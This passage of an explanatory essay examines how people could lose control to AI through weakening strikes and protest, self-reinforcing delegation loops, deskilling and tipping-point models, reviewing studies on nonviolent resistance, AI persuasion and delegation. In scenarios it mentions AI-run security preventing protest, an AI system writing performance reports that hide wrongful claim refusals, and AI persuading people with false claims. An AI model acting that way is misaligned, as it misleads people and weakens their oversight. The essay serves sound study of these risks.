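More recent campaigns have done worse. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth puts the success rate of nonviolent revolutions at up to 65 per cent in the 1990s and below 34 per cent since 2010. Average peak participation fell from 2.7 to 1.3 per cent of the population over the same period. Chenoweth attributes the decline mainly to changes in the movements, which have become smaller, rely too much on demonstrations and social media, and more often have a violent fringe. Governments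 may also have learned to divide movements from within.

Researchers also dispute the older findings. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reanalysed Chenoweth and Stephan's work and concluded that some results had been misreported in ways that favoured civil resistance, and that others changed under modest and reasonable changes to the statistical model. They find no clear basis for the claim that nonviolent campaigns are much more effective than violent ones, though they don't claim that nonviolence backfires. Their criticism concerns that comparison and leaves open how many people a movement needs, but it is still a reason not to rely on precise numbers from these data.

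### What the crowd can withhold

Even if the 3.5 per cent rule is reliable, it comes from cases in which governments needed the people who were protesting. Chenoweth argues that large movements win largely by getting the groups that keep a government running to withdraw their support. In Serbia in 2000, security forces refused orders to shoot at demonstrators. Such refusals are more likely when the protesters include officers' friends and relatives, which is one reason a movement's size and diversity help. Personal ties of this kind would not restrain an AI system that directs armed drones.

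Bahrain may be an early example of what happens when that link is weak. Its government could rely on foreign recruits in its police and on troops from Saudi Arabia, few of whom had family among the protesters. Six per cent of the population protested, which is a very large crowd, but they had little influence over the people suppressing them.

People can also gain leverage by stopping work. In February 2020, hospital workers in Hong Kong went on strike to make the government close the border with mainland China and keep the coronavirus out. They were a tiny part of the population, yet the government closed all but three of its checkpoints. In Poland, the Solidarity movement began with a strike by shipyard workers in Gdańsk in 1980 and within months had 10 million members, about a third of the workforce according to Harvard Kennedy School. The government cracked down on it, but could hardly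 run the shipyards, mines and railways without workers like those who had joined.

In *The decline in success of nonviolent conflicts*, a graduate student paper from Uppsala University, Holmberg (2023) tried to separate numbers from leverage statistically. He compares campaigns from 1945 to 1999 with campaigns from 2000 to 2013, and finds that the later ones mobilised fewer people and made less successful use of their opponents' dependence on them. AI can't explain the decline, because nearly all of it happened before AI could replace many workers. But the decline means that people would begin any struggle over AI with movements that were already getting weaker.

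### A general strike that fails

A made-up example shows how numbers and leverage combine. Suppose that the owners of a country's AI systems will make concessions only if a strike stops 5 per cent of essential output, such as power, food, transport and medical care. Let h be the share of this output that humans supply, and x the share of the human contribution that stops. The strike then stops a share hx of all essential output. For it to work,

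hx ≥ 0.05, so x ≥ 0.05 / h.

| Share of essential output that humans supply | Share of the human contribution that must stop |
|---|---|
| 60% | 8% |
| 40% | 13% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5% | 100% |
| 4% | not even a general strike is enough |

The starting figure of 60 per cent is roughly the share of US GDP paid to labour, which, as Kulveit and colleagues note, has barely changed for over a century. It is only a convenient place to start. If everyone in the United States stopped work today, far more than 60 per cent of output would stop, because most machines still need people to run them.

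In the example, enough strikers can force a concession only while the human share is above a hard threshold of 5 per cent. Crossing it doesn't require a feedback loop. If the share fell by exactly one percentage point a year, for reasons unrelated to earlier losses, it would still cross the threshold after 55 years.

They might not notice much for most of that time. In the first 35 years, the strike they would need grows from 8 to 20 per cent of the human contribution, which is hard but possible. In the next 15 years it grows from 20 to 50 per cent, and five years after that everyone would have to strike. After the first 35 years, a union leader could truthfully say that strikes were still possible, and might expect the next 20 years to be like the last 20.

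In practice, people would lose the ability to force a concession well before their share of essential output fell to 5 per cent, because no strike includes everyone. If strikers can never withdraw more than a third of the human contribution, roughly what Solidarity might have managed if all its members had stopped work, humans need to supply at least 15 per cent of essential output (0.05 divided by a third). If strikers can withdraw only a tenth of the human contribution, humans need to supply 50 per cent. Whether people can force a concession therefore depends as much on how well they can organise as on how much of the work they do, and could differ between two countries with the same human share of output.

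This is made worse because people wait for others to join first. If a strike needs 8 per cent of workers to succeed, a worker who sees 5 per cent on the street might reasonably join, but if it needs 50 per cent, the same turnout suggests that the strikers are about to lose their jobs. Falling leverage therefore raises people's thresholds for joining, and a strike that would have enough support to win may fail to start.

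#### Spare capacity

The example assumes that nobody replaces the strikers. But a union can lose its leverage once an AI alternative is ready, even if nobody has used it yet. Suppose idle AI systems could take over 10 per cent of essential output within a few days. A strike would then have to stop 15 per cent of output to cause a net loss of 5 per cent. With a human share of 60 per cent, a quarter of the human contribution must stop instead of a twelfth, and the hard threshold rises from 5 to 15 per cent.

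With enough spare AI capacity, employers could make strikes ineffective while people still do most of the work. An employer might keep human staff for years because customers like them or because dismissals are expensive, but also keep a system that could replace them within days. Measurements of the human share of output would show no change, even though the staff could no longer win a strike. However, spare capacity is expensive to maintain, and employers may overestimate how much they have because untested systems often fail.

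### Other kinds of leverage

People's share of output can understate their leverage, because some jobs stop other people or machines from working when nobody does them. If humans supply only 4 per cent of essential output but do all the power grid repairs, a strike by a few thousand technicians could eventually stop most of the economy, including AI. Chenoweth makes a similar point about warehouse workers, grocers and nurses, whose strikes during the Covid-19 pandemic often won masks, gloves and hazard pay immediately.

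This is the best reason to doubt that leverage falls in proportion to the human share of work. But relying on a few thousand technicians is risky. An owner can pay a small group very well, and has more reason to automate their jobs than any others. The technicians may also strike only for higher pay for themselves, and go back to work when they get it.

People also have leverage that doesn't come from work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, according to Kulveit and colleagues, so a boycott can hurt a company that no longer employs anyone. That works only while people have their own money to spend, and most people earn it by working. Shareholders can replace a company's directors without stopping production. People with physical access to a data centre can cut its power, especially if it has the human-held shutdown controls that Gruetzemacher recommends. If citizens have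 no leverage over their government, their allies abroad may still be able to withhold chips or fuel that the country imports.

Law may be the most important of these. Brechenmacher and Joshi (2026) argue from the experience of other backsliding democracies that mass protest has to feed into an electoral strategy (*Protests Like No Kings Can Only Go So Far to Stem Authoritarianism*). On that view, protesters don't need to stop 5 per cent of anything if they can help elect a government that will withdraw the AI systems. The hard threshold in the example would matter only once elections no longer decided who controls AI.

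Like the council's veto, though, ownership and law work only if somebody enforces them. If AI systems under a director's control run the share register, the bank and the locks on the data centre, people could lose several kinds of leverage at once. These kinds of leverage would be a real backup for lost labour power only if different people and systems controlled them.

The share of essential output that strikers must stop to win a concession also depends on what they demand, so it isn't fixed at 5 per cent. The Hong Kong hospital workers asked for a measure that their government could accept. Owners who stood to lose all control over their AI systems might put up with a much bigger stoppage. If strikers had to stop 20 per cent of essential output to move them, a general strike would fail once humans supplied less than that. People might therefore still win small concessions, such as a right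 to have a human hear an appeal, long after they had lost the power to win back full control.

Finally, strikers who stop essential output also lose it themselves. A hospital strike hurts patients, and people who block food deliveries go hungry, while AI systems don't need food. The side that can hold out longer usually wins, and AI systems with their own power supply could keep running for a long time. Chenoweth describes how movements in India, Poland and South Africa built alternative institutions to meet needs that their governments ignored. A town with stored food and neighbours used to helping one another could keep up a strike for weeks instead of days.

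### AI as an organiser and as an obstacle

AI could also change how many people take part. In Granovetter's altered crowd, only one person riots, although everyone would if each knew that the other 99 would join. An app could collect conditional pledges ("I will strike if 50,000 others do") and announce the strike only when enough people had signed to satisfy every condition, so nobody would have to go first. With pledges like these, all 100 people in the altered crowd would join. AI systems could help by translating between groups, answering people's worries and working out which jobs matter most.

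But a list of pledges also identifies the people who made them. In the original crowd, an employer who knew everyone's threshold could prevent the riot by paying the one person with threshold 1 to stay at home. Finding that person without such a list is nearly impossible, though an AI system that reads everyone's messages might manage it. Chenoweth observes that digital organising already makes surveillance easier and gives governments a channel for misinformation, and that movements which gather quickly online often lack the organisation to negotiate or keep going.

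Which effect is stronger probably depends on who runs the tools. A union that keeps its pledges on its own encrypted servers may gain more from AI than its opponents. If workers organise on a platform owned by the company they want to strike against, the company can find out how many have pledged before the workers can.

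## Which feedback loops speed the decline?

In the strike example, the human share of essential output fell by one percentage point a year, regardless of earlier losses. If each loss helps to cause the next, people have less time. Suppose the share still starts at 60 per cent and falls by one point in the first year, but each year's loss is 5 per cent bigger than the last. The share then reaches 5 per cent after about 27 years instead of 55. The fall from 20 to 5 per cent, when the strike people need grows fastest, shortens proportionally more, from 15 years to less than five.

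When losses help to cause further losses, they form a positive feedback loop, where "positive" means self-amplifying rather than beneficial. Kulveit and colleagues describe several that could reduce human control. It is worth checking whether the last step of each leads back to the first, because a chain of causes that doesn't will eventually run out.

### Pressure to delegate

Suppose two insurers compete for the same customers. One lets an AI system settle claims without a human check, saves money and cuts its prices. The other has to do the same or lose customers, so people decide fewer claims whichever company wins.

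Delegating one task to AI creates a feedback loop only if it makes delegating the next more attractive, which it might do in several ways. The insurer can spend its savings on better AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect investors to favour companies that can grow by copying software instead of training people for years. Human checks also become slower relative to the other steps. When a claim took a week, an hour's review made little difference, but if AI systems at the garage and the insurer do everything else in seconds, that hour is nearly the whole delay. The law adds to the pressure because an employer must pay a clerk at least the minimum wage, plus social security contributions, while an AI system involves few equivalent costs.

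Governments put similar pressure on one another. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) note in *Superintelligence Strategy* that no authority stands above states, so each tries to preserve its strength relative to its rivals. If a rival's army speeds up by delegating decisions to AI, a government that keeps people in charge of its own army risks falling behind, even if its voters prefer human control.

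Companies and states clearly compete, but it is doubtful that human oversight seriously handicaps them. Kulveit and colleagues base their claim that it does on incentives, not on data about companies that kept people in charge and failed. An insurer whose staff catch expensive mistakes could do better than one without such staff, at least until AI systems make so few mistakes that checking costs more than it saves.

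### Money and politics

As AI replaces workers, more of a country's income goes to the owners of AI and less to wages. The owners can spend some of that income on lobbying and advertising. If that wins them lower taxes on AI or weaker rules on human oversight, companies replace more workers and more income shifts to the owners.

Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence both government policy and attitudes to smoking. So economic power can buy political influence, but in many countries the tobacco companies later lost much of theirs, and governments taxed cigarettes heavily and banned advertisements for them. The doctors, voters and judges who turned against the industry didn't need cigarettes to do their jobs, whereas people who can't work without AI may be more reluctant to restrict it. The feedback loop also requires that lobbying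 lead companies to replace workers faster, and there is still no estimate of how much faster that would be.

At first, this loop moves influence from some people to others, so humans' total share of control needn't fall. But the owners may not keep what they gain. Kulveit and colleagues cite AI researcher Beren Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Owners who let AI systems run their companies and choose their investments could also lose power, even if the shares stay in their names.

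### States that need their citizens less

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states built schools and extended political rights largely because they needed their citizens' taxes, work and military service. Their examples include South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education, and democracy followed about two generations later.

AI could make this process run backwards. If taxes on AI profits fund the state and AI systems staff its offices and army, a government loses little by neglecting schools or ignoring protests. Citizens with less education and fewer rights then contribute less and find it harder to object, which makes the government rely on AI even more. Hendrycks and colleagues make a related point about power between countries, which used to depend partly on population size. Because AI agents can turn "capital into labor", a state's power may instead depend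 on how good its AI is and how many chips it has to run it.

The closest existing comparison is with rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil instead of taxes. According to Kulveit and colleagues, people who pay no tax engage less in politics, and the government can use its income to keep the elite and the army loyal.

The comparison with oil states may overstate the danger, because institutions that are strong before the money arrives may survive it. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, and political scientists disagree about how much oil contributes to autocracy in other oil states. The comparison may also understate the danger, since even an oil state needs people as soldiers, police officers and civil servants, and some of them can refuse orders. No state yet gets most of its revenue from AI, so nobody has observed this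 loop directly.

### Culture and persuasion

In the past, an idea could survive only if people passed it on, and one that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this check weakens once AI systems write, select and recommend much of what people read. Ideas can then spread whether or not they benefit people, including the idea that it is normal to leave decisions to AI. If people act on that idea, AI systems produce more of the culture, and that output trains the next systems.

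Part of this has already happened on a small scale. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes took on a moody, occasionally hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and AI models from other companies later showed the same behaviour after a few lines of prompting. The harm was slight, as Kulveit and colleagues say. The case shows that a pattern can pass from one AI system through human culture into others, but not that people lose control as a result.

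In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how much AI can influence people's opinions, running four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions, who chose the topics, did paid research and competed for a £1,000 prize. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the other experiment, professional fundraisers persuaded participants to give an extra 6.6 pence of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, while an AI system got 21.3 pence.

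AI's advantage seems to come mainly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

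One conversation had little lasting effect, however. Five to ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A feedback loop would therefore need repeated contact, such as asking the same assistant for advice every day. The participants were also paid to chat with strangers, and unpaid people might stop reading after the first 294 words. And nobody tried to persuade the participants to hand decisions over to AI, which is the step that matters for this loop.

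Persuasive AI could also help people regain control. Hackenburg and colleagues note that small charities and activists could use it against richer opponents. But they add that the companies supplying it can decide which positions their models will argue for, so even equal access might not help both sides equally.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer interactions with Anthropic's AI model Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for signs of harmful influence. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. About one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would have 76,000 of these a day. Software development made up about 40 per cent of use and carried very little risk. Cases in which the harm seemed to have happened were rarer than cases with the potential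 for it. The analysis covers one week of one company's product and counts conversations, so it can't show whether people who let Claude decide something in December delegated more in January.

### Skills

People who delegate a task practise it less. If they get worse at it, the AI system looks better by comparison and they have more reason to delegate, as in Sahoo's account of public institutions. The evidence is best for the step from less practice to weaker skills, though it is mixed.

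During a colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of four Polish centres that introduced such a system. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and in 22.4 per cent of 648 procedures after. The comparison wasn't randomised, so a different mix of patients or the time of year could explain some of the drop.

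Pedersen, Mori and colleagues found no such loss in Norway (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of procedures before they had AI and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Less experienced doctors did so in 31.9 per cent before, 39.5 per cent with AI, and 36.3 per cent afterwards. The difference between their first and last rates was not significant.

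Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the doctors in Poland did worse because they were still using AI in their other procedures, and that the effect may fade once doctors stop using it. But their margin of error includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent among the experienced doctors, which is close to the Polish result. AI also didn't help those doctors find more polyps while they had it, so they may never have relied on it much. The experienced doctors in both studies had learned the job without AI, and a doctor who has always had it may have no earlier skill to return to.

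Experiments with students are closer to that situation. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey access to GPT-4 while they practised maths. Those with an ordinary chat interface did 48 per cent better in practice than students without AI. In the exam, where nobody had AI, they did 17 per cent worse. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented the loss, so the design of a system matters as well as whether people use it. Neither this experiment nor the colonoscopy studies tested whether people whose skills have declined then delegate more, which would complete the feedback loop.

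Skills can also disappear because people expect AI to replace them. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. Students avoid a profession they think has no future, employers stop training people for it, and the money goes into AI instead.

Suppose a hospital has 40 radiologists, one of whom retires each year, and new ones stop arriving because everyone expects AI to read the scans soon. After ten years it has 30 left and has to buy an AI system, even if AI has turned out worse than expected. If it then starts training people again, which takes ten years, it will be down to 20 before the first new radiologist arrives. The hospital comes to depend on AI partly because people expected it to, and rebuilding the staff would take decades even if everyone agreed to do it.

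### How the loops strengthen one another

These loops might be manageable if they stayed separate. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between them don't inherently favor human interests. Governments can regulate companies, voters can replace governments, and public opinion can influence both, but a company can also lobby the ministry that regulates it. If people lose influence in the economy, whoever gains it can use it to weaken people's influence over politics and culture too.

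Attempts to fix one system can also weaken human control over another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone a basic income. This keeps people from going hungry, but someone who used to pay 10,000 euros a year in tax now receives 20,000 from the state. That person now depends on a government that no longer needs their taxes. A later government could try to silence its critics by threatening their income, and they would have no taxes to withhold in return.

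Kulveit and colleagues see the same problem in culture and politics. If governments regulate AI-made culture, they gain power over what citizens read and say. If citizens get more direct power over the government, anyone who can manipulate public opinion gains more power over it too.

People who depend on the state can keep their influence as long as elections work. Pensioners get much of their income from the state, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut pensions because older people vote. But pensioners live alongside workers who pay taxes, can strike, and expect a pension themselves one day. If nearly everyone lived on state payments, people would have to rely on elections alone. Giving people shares in AI companies might reduce the risk of their losing influence, since the government wouldn't have to approve the payments every year, though people would still need courts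 to protect their shares.

The case for mutual reinforcement rests on reasoning about incentives and on examples such as tobacco lobbying. It doesn't include measurements of how much a loss in one system speeds up losses in the others. Without those measurements, nobody can say whether the combined decline would be slightly faster or many times faster than the separate ones.

### When the damage weakens the response

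People would surely try to stop the decline if it got bad enough, and the essay *Disempowerment spirals* offers a general explanation of why they might fail. A disempowerment spiral is a feedback loop in which a threat reduces the ability to respond to it. When organised crime takes over a city, for example, it intimidates witnesses and bribes police officers, which makes the next crime easier to get away with.

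The essay divides the ability to respond into reasoning (noticing a problem and working out what to do), implementation (being able to do it) and coordination (getting people to act together). The benefits office could lose each of these in turn. If managers judge the AI system by performance reports that it writes itself, they may not notice that it is wrongly refusing claims. If they do notice, they may have no caseworkers to take over. And if claimants get their information from different AI assistants, they may not agree that there is a problem.

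On this account, a spiral passes its critical threshold while people still have a lot of power, because their ability to respond shrinks as the problem grows. Suppose replacing an AI system would take 50 trained caseworkers in its first year and ten more each year after that, as the system takes on more kinds of claim. If the office starts with 200 caseworkers and loses 15 a year, it has 125 left after five years and needs 100. A year later it has 110 and needs 110. The year after that it has 95 and needs 120, so it can no longer replace the system, although nearly half of the original staff still work there.

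Most of the essay's examples, including HIV, cults and failing companies, are analogies in which the spiral is easy to see. Plenty of people do leave cults, and some cities have broken the power of organised crime. The argument that most existential risks would involve a spiral is informal and, by the essay's own account, not "tight". It does identify something to check, though, because an office can count its caseworkers and test whether they could take over, even if nobody can measure the human share of control.

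### Forces that push back

Some feedback loops work in the other direction, so that more delegation causes more resistance to it.

Jobs lost to AI, or an AI scandal, can cause a public backlash. Voters then elect politicians who restrict AI, and delegation slows. Regulation also works as negative feedback if visible harm leads to stricter rules. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a rule sacrifices, the more companies gain by getting round it. For instance, if a law required a human to decide every benefit claim, an office could comply by having a clerk approve 500 AI recommendations an hour, at about seven seconds each.

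Liability slows this loop by making delegation more expensive when it goes wrong. If an AI system wrongly refuses cancer treatment to hundreds of patients and courts order the health insurer to compensate them, its directors may decide that doctors should review every refusal. This works as long as people can show that a decision was wrong and that a human would have done better. Once AI makes fewer mistakes than doctors do, patients may sue hospitals for not using it, and liability then speeds up the loop.

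People may also want to deal with other people. As AI makes other things cheaper, they could spend more on human teachers, carers and musicians, which would keep wages up and preserve some leverage. But people can have jobs without having control. A waiter in a restaurant where an AI system sets the prices, menu and shifts has an income but very little say in how the place is run. Like a boycott, demand for human service depends on customers having their own money.

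### Would there be a revolt?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out most of this resistance. Jedlička objects that their feedback loops only ever make things worse, and that they treat the public as passive when it would organise, strike and perhaps riot. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička notes that the people whose jobs AI threatens are now often highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers were.

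Jedlička also draws on reactance, people's tendency to resist when something seems to threaten their freedom. If AI systems watch people and tell them what to do, resistance may grow as the systems gain influence. If enough people believe that AI is about to take over, they may also act early and prevent it. Jedlička calls this kind of disruption a "social singularity", as distinct from the technological singularity, which is a threshold in AI development. Because countries have different laws and histories, he expects their paths to diverge instead of leading to the "global and permanent" loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

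The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss regulation, taxes on AI and cultural resistance, but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. They say much less about strikes and political conflict, and they mention protest mainly to explain how an AI-run security service could prevent it. A country whose workers have stopped objecting is very different from one whose workers are on the streets, and they explain little about how a society gets from one to the other.

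But Jedlička shows only that resistance is likely, and it may not be strong enough. If the loops take away three points of human control a year and a backlash wins back one, the decline slows but continues. He accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that present protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. Some of the forces he describes would also help AI spread. For example, people whose income depends on AI companies could form a bloc that defends those companies. Resistance also may not grow as control is lost, because reactance requires people to feel that they are losing something, and a family that lets an AI assistant choose its insurance mostly feels relieved.

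If countries take different paths, one that has kept its skills and leverage could help people in one that hasn't to recover control. Kulveit and colleagues counter that states compete with each other. If countries that limit AI grow more slowly, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least control. The strength of this effect depends on how much growth a country gives up by keeping people in charge, which is as uncertain for states as it is for insurers.

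Much therefore depends on when people resist. The Hollywood writers went on strike while the studios still needed them, and they won limits on how studios could use AI. The same strike would achieve little against a studio that could produce scripts without them. Jedlička himself thinks events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly breaks out, and that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades. The coming years could be as turbulent as he expects and still end as Kulveit and colleagues fear, if people revolt only after they have lost the means to win.

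## When does a decline have a tipping point, and when is it only a slide?

People could lose nearly all their influence, and lose it quickly, without ever passing a tipping point. Suppose they control 90 per cent of a country's resources and AI systems control the other 10 per cent. The AI-controlled part grows 20 percentage points a year faster than the human part (as a continuous rate). If h is the human share after t years, then

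h / (1 − h) = 9e^(−0.2t).

The human share reaches 50 per cent after about 11 years, 10 per cent after about 22 and 1 per cent after about 34. It falls by 1.8 points a year at first, by 5 points a year around year 11, and slowly again towards the end. The growth rates are the same before and after year 11, although the fall looks like a collapse on a graph.

Recovery is just as smooth. If people reversed the difference in year 22, so that their own resources grew 20 points faster, they would be back at 50 per cent in year 33 and at 90 per cent in year 44. This kind of decline is only a slide, because recovery would take longer if it started later but would never become impossible.

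A slide can still take people past a threshold that has a separate cause. If the human share of essential output followed the same curve, it would drop below 5 per cent after about 26 years, and the general strike described earlier would stop working. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) describes such a slide in a model of natural selection. The share of people who stay independent of AI depends on how often AI fails. In one example, half of them stay independent if the chance of a failure within a human generation is 15 per cent, and a tenth if it is 3 per cent. The share shrinks smoothly as AI gets more reliable, but it may end up too small for people to restrain AI.

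A decline has a tipping point only if it continues by itself below some level and stops or reverses above it. A feedback loop is not enough to create one. When each year's loss was 5 per cent bigger than the last, the human share fell faster each year, but there was no level above which the decline stopped or reversed.

### Two stable states

A stable state is one that a system returns to after a small disturbance, as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. A bistable system has two stable states, like a tray with two hollows separated by a ridge. The ridge is the basin boundary, and a marble that starts just to either side of it ends up in the hollow on that side.

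Suppose the AI system at the benefits office decides 40 per cent of claims and a team of 30 caseworkers decides the rest. If ten caseworkers leave, the other 20 can train replacements and the team grows back. If 20 leave, the remaining ten are too busy to train anyone, more of them quit, and soon the team is gone. The tipping point is somewhere between ten and 20 remaining caseworkers.

Now the office lets the AI system decide more claims. When the AI share reaches 60 per cent, even a full team breaks up, because too little interesting work is left to keep experienced people. The manager cuts the share back to 55 per cent, but the team doesn't return, since there is nobody to train newcomers. A new team forms only when the share falls to 20 per cent, which leaves beginners plenty of easy claims to learn on. Between 20 and 60 per cent, the office may have a full team or none, depending on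 its past. This is called hysteresis.

*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) describes a mathematical model with a tipping point. Below a critical intensity of AI use, a person's capacity to adapt has two stable states, one high and one at zero, with a threshold between them. As AI use approaches the critical intensity, the high state and the threshold move towards each other until they meet and vanish. Above the critical intensity, capacity falls to zero from any starting point. Because zero is also stable at lower intensities, someone who has lost the capacity doesn't get it back by using AI slightly less.

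There are therefore two kinds of critical level, one in what people can still do and one in the amount or capability of the AI. An office can pass its 60 per cent mark while all 30 caseworkers still work there.

### When people rely on whatever works best

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, ask when delegation leads to two stable states and when it leads to one. They model someone who does many similar tasks and delegates some of them to AI. Let s be the person's skill, a the AI system's skill and p the fraction of tasks delegated, all between 0 and 1. Skill changes at the rate

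ds/dt = s(1 − s)[(1 − p)(1 − s) − Δps].

The term (1 − p)(1 − s) represents learning. People learn from the tasks they do themselves, and learn less as they approach mastery. The term Δps represents forgetting, which grows with delegation. The coefficient Δ sets the strength of forgetting relative to learning. The factor s(1 − s) keeps skill between 0 and 1.

Delegation changes at the rate

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²].

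Here (1 − s)² measures how badly the person does the task, and (1 − a)² measures how badly the AI system does it. The person delegates more when their own performance gets worse and less when the AI system's does. The constant κ sets how quickly they adjust.

Suppose first that an employer fixes p, the share of tasks delegated, so the delegation equation does not apply. More delegation then lowers skill, but there is no tipping point, because skill settles at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp) wherever it started. With Δ = 2, someone who delegates 20 per cent of tasks ends up with a skill of 2/3, and someone who delegates half ends up with 1/3. If the employer later cuts delegation from 50 to 20 per cent, skill rises from 1/3 back to 2/3.

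When people adjust their delegation to results, the same forgetting produces two stable states. In one, the person has full skill and delegates nothing. In the other, they have no skill and delegate everything. Between them lies a saddle point, where all the forces balance but a small push in most directions sends the person off towards one of the stable states. It lies where the person is exactly as good as the AI system and delegates a fraction

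p = (1 − a)/(1 − a + Δa).

With Δ = 2 and an AI skill of 0.5, the saddle point is at a delegation of 1/3, and the basin boundary is a curve that runs through it. A person with a skill of 0.5 who delegates slightly less than a third of their tasks gets enough practice to overtake the AI system, then delegates less and practises even more. If they delegate slightly more than a third, they fall behind the AI system, delegate more and practise even less.

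If AI skill rises to 0.8, the saddle point moves to a delegation of 1/9. Huang and Vishnoi prove that better AI never shrinks the low-skill basin, and that for any starting point strictly inside the range, there is a level of AI skill at which the boundary passes through that point. For example, a person with a skill of 0.5 who delegates 20 per cent of tasks heads towards full skill with the weaker AI system but towards none with the stronger one, even though they have changed nothing about how they work. With the stronger system, their skill still rises at first, because a person who does 80 per cent of the tasks learns more than they forget. It starts to fall only later, as they delegate more.

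Going back to the weaker AI system helps users only if they do it early. Once their skill is below 0.5 and they delegate more than a third of their tasks, their skill will settle at a low level even with the weaker system.

Huang and Vishnoi show that someone who starts out worse than an AI system may do better with it at first, but eventually does worse than if they had never used it. In their simulations, better AI can make the early benefit last much longer. The eventual disadvantage depends on the assumption that people who practise alone eventually become perfect, and so overtake any AI system that isn't. For tasks at which AI stays ahead of everyone, a person who delegates would still lose their skill, but the work would be better.

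Huang and Vishnoi also varied the model, mostly in simulations rather than proofs, and the two stable states remained under nearly every change. If people learn from the AI system's answers, the lower state rises above zero, to about 0.27 when learning from AI is half as strong as forgetting and the AI's skill is 0.8. The mechanism disappears only when AI output is exactly as good as the person using it, because the person then gains nothing by delegating.

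The paper does not test its model on real people. It explains how to estimate the model's constants from records of who delegated which tasks and how well they did without AI, and illustrates the method with invented data. It also describes results that would count against the model, such as people on opposite sides of the estimated boundary doing equally well in the long run, or better AI not moving the boundary.

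### A critical level of AI capability?

*The enrichment paradox*, by Jeongju Park, Musu Kim and Sekyung Han, goes further and puts a number on the threshold. In the same letters as before, the equations are

ds/dt = α(s + ε)(1 − s)(1 − p) − βsp

dp/dt = γ(a − s)p(1 − p) + δp²(1 − p).

Skill again grows with practice (at a rate α) and decays with delegation (at a rate β). The small constant ε is the capacity to relearn a skill that is nearly gone. People delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others around them delegate (the δ term). If AI capability is below 1, there are again two stable states: full skill without delegation, and no skill with full delegation.

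Park and colleagues then simulated groups of 100 people at 50 levels of AI capability, with some randomness in each person's behavior. Average skill ended above 0.80 when AI capability was below 0.80, but it ended at 0.594 when capability was 0.85, at 0.162 when it was 0.90, and at 0.045 when it was 0.95. The drop is steepest near 0.85, which they call the critical threshold. With other settings, the threshold was between about 0.82 and 0.92.

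Without randomness, the equations have no such threshold at 0.85, and the state of full skill remains stable until AI capability reaches 1. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to chance fluctuations that push people over the basin boundary early. But the 0.85 figure probably depends on people's starting point as well as on AI capability. The simulated people began with a skill of about 0.8 and delegated about a tenth of their tasks. In a separate calculation without randomness, people who began with a skill of 0.95 and delegated 2 per cent stayed near full skill for any AI capability below 1.

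#### The evidence for the model

Park and colleagues calibrated the rate of forgetting in four areas, using studies of students, colonoscopy doctors, drivers with satellite navigation and airline pilots.

| Area | Decline in skill | Period | Rate of forgetting β |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Colonoscopy | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.02 per week |
| Navigation | 30% | 36 months | 0.01 per month |
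| Flying | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month |

Each rate comes from a single figure through the formula β = −ln(1 − decline)/time. Any decline over any period would have given some value of β, so the model could not have failed this test, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. The formula also describes exponential decay with constant delegation, so it leaves out the feedback loop that creates the threshold. Some of the declines are rough too. The 30 per cent for navigation comes from a correlation between satellite navigation use and loss of spatial memory, which doesn't translate directly into a percentage. The Norwegian colonoscopy study, which found hardly any loss, would have given a much lower rate than the Polish one.

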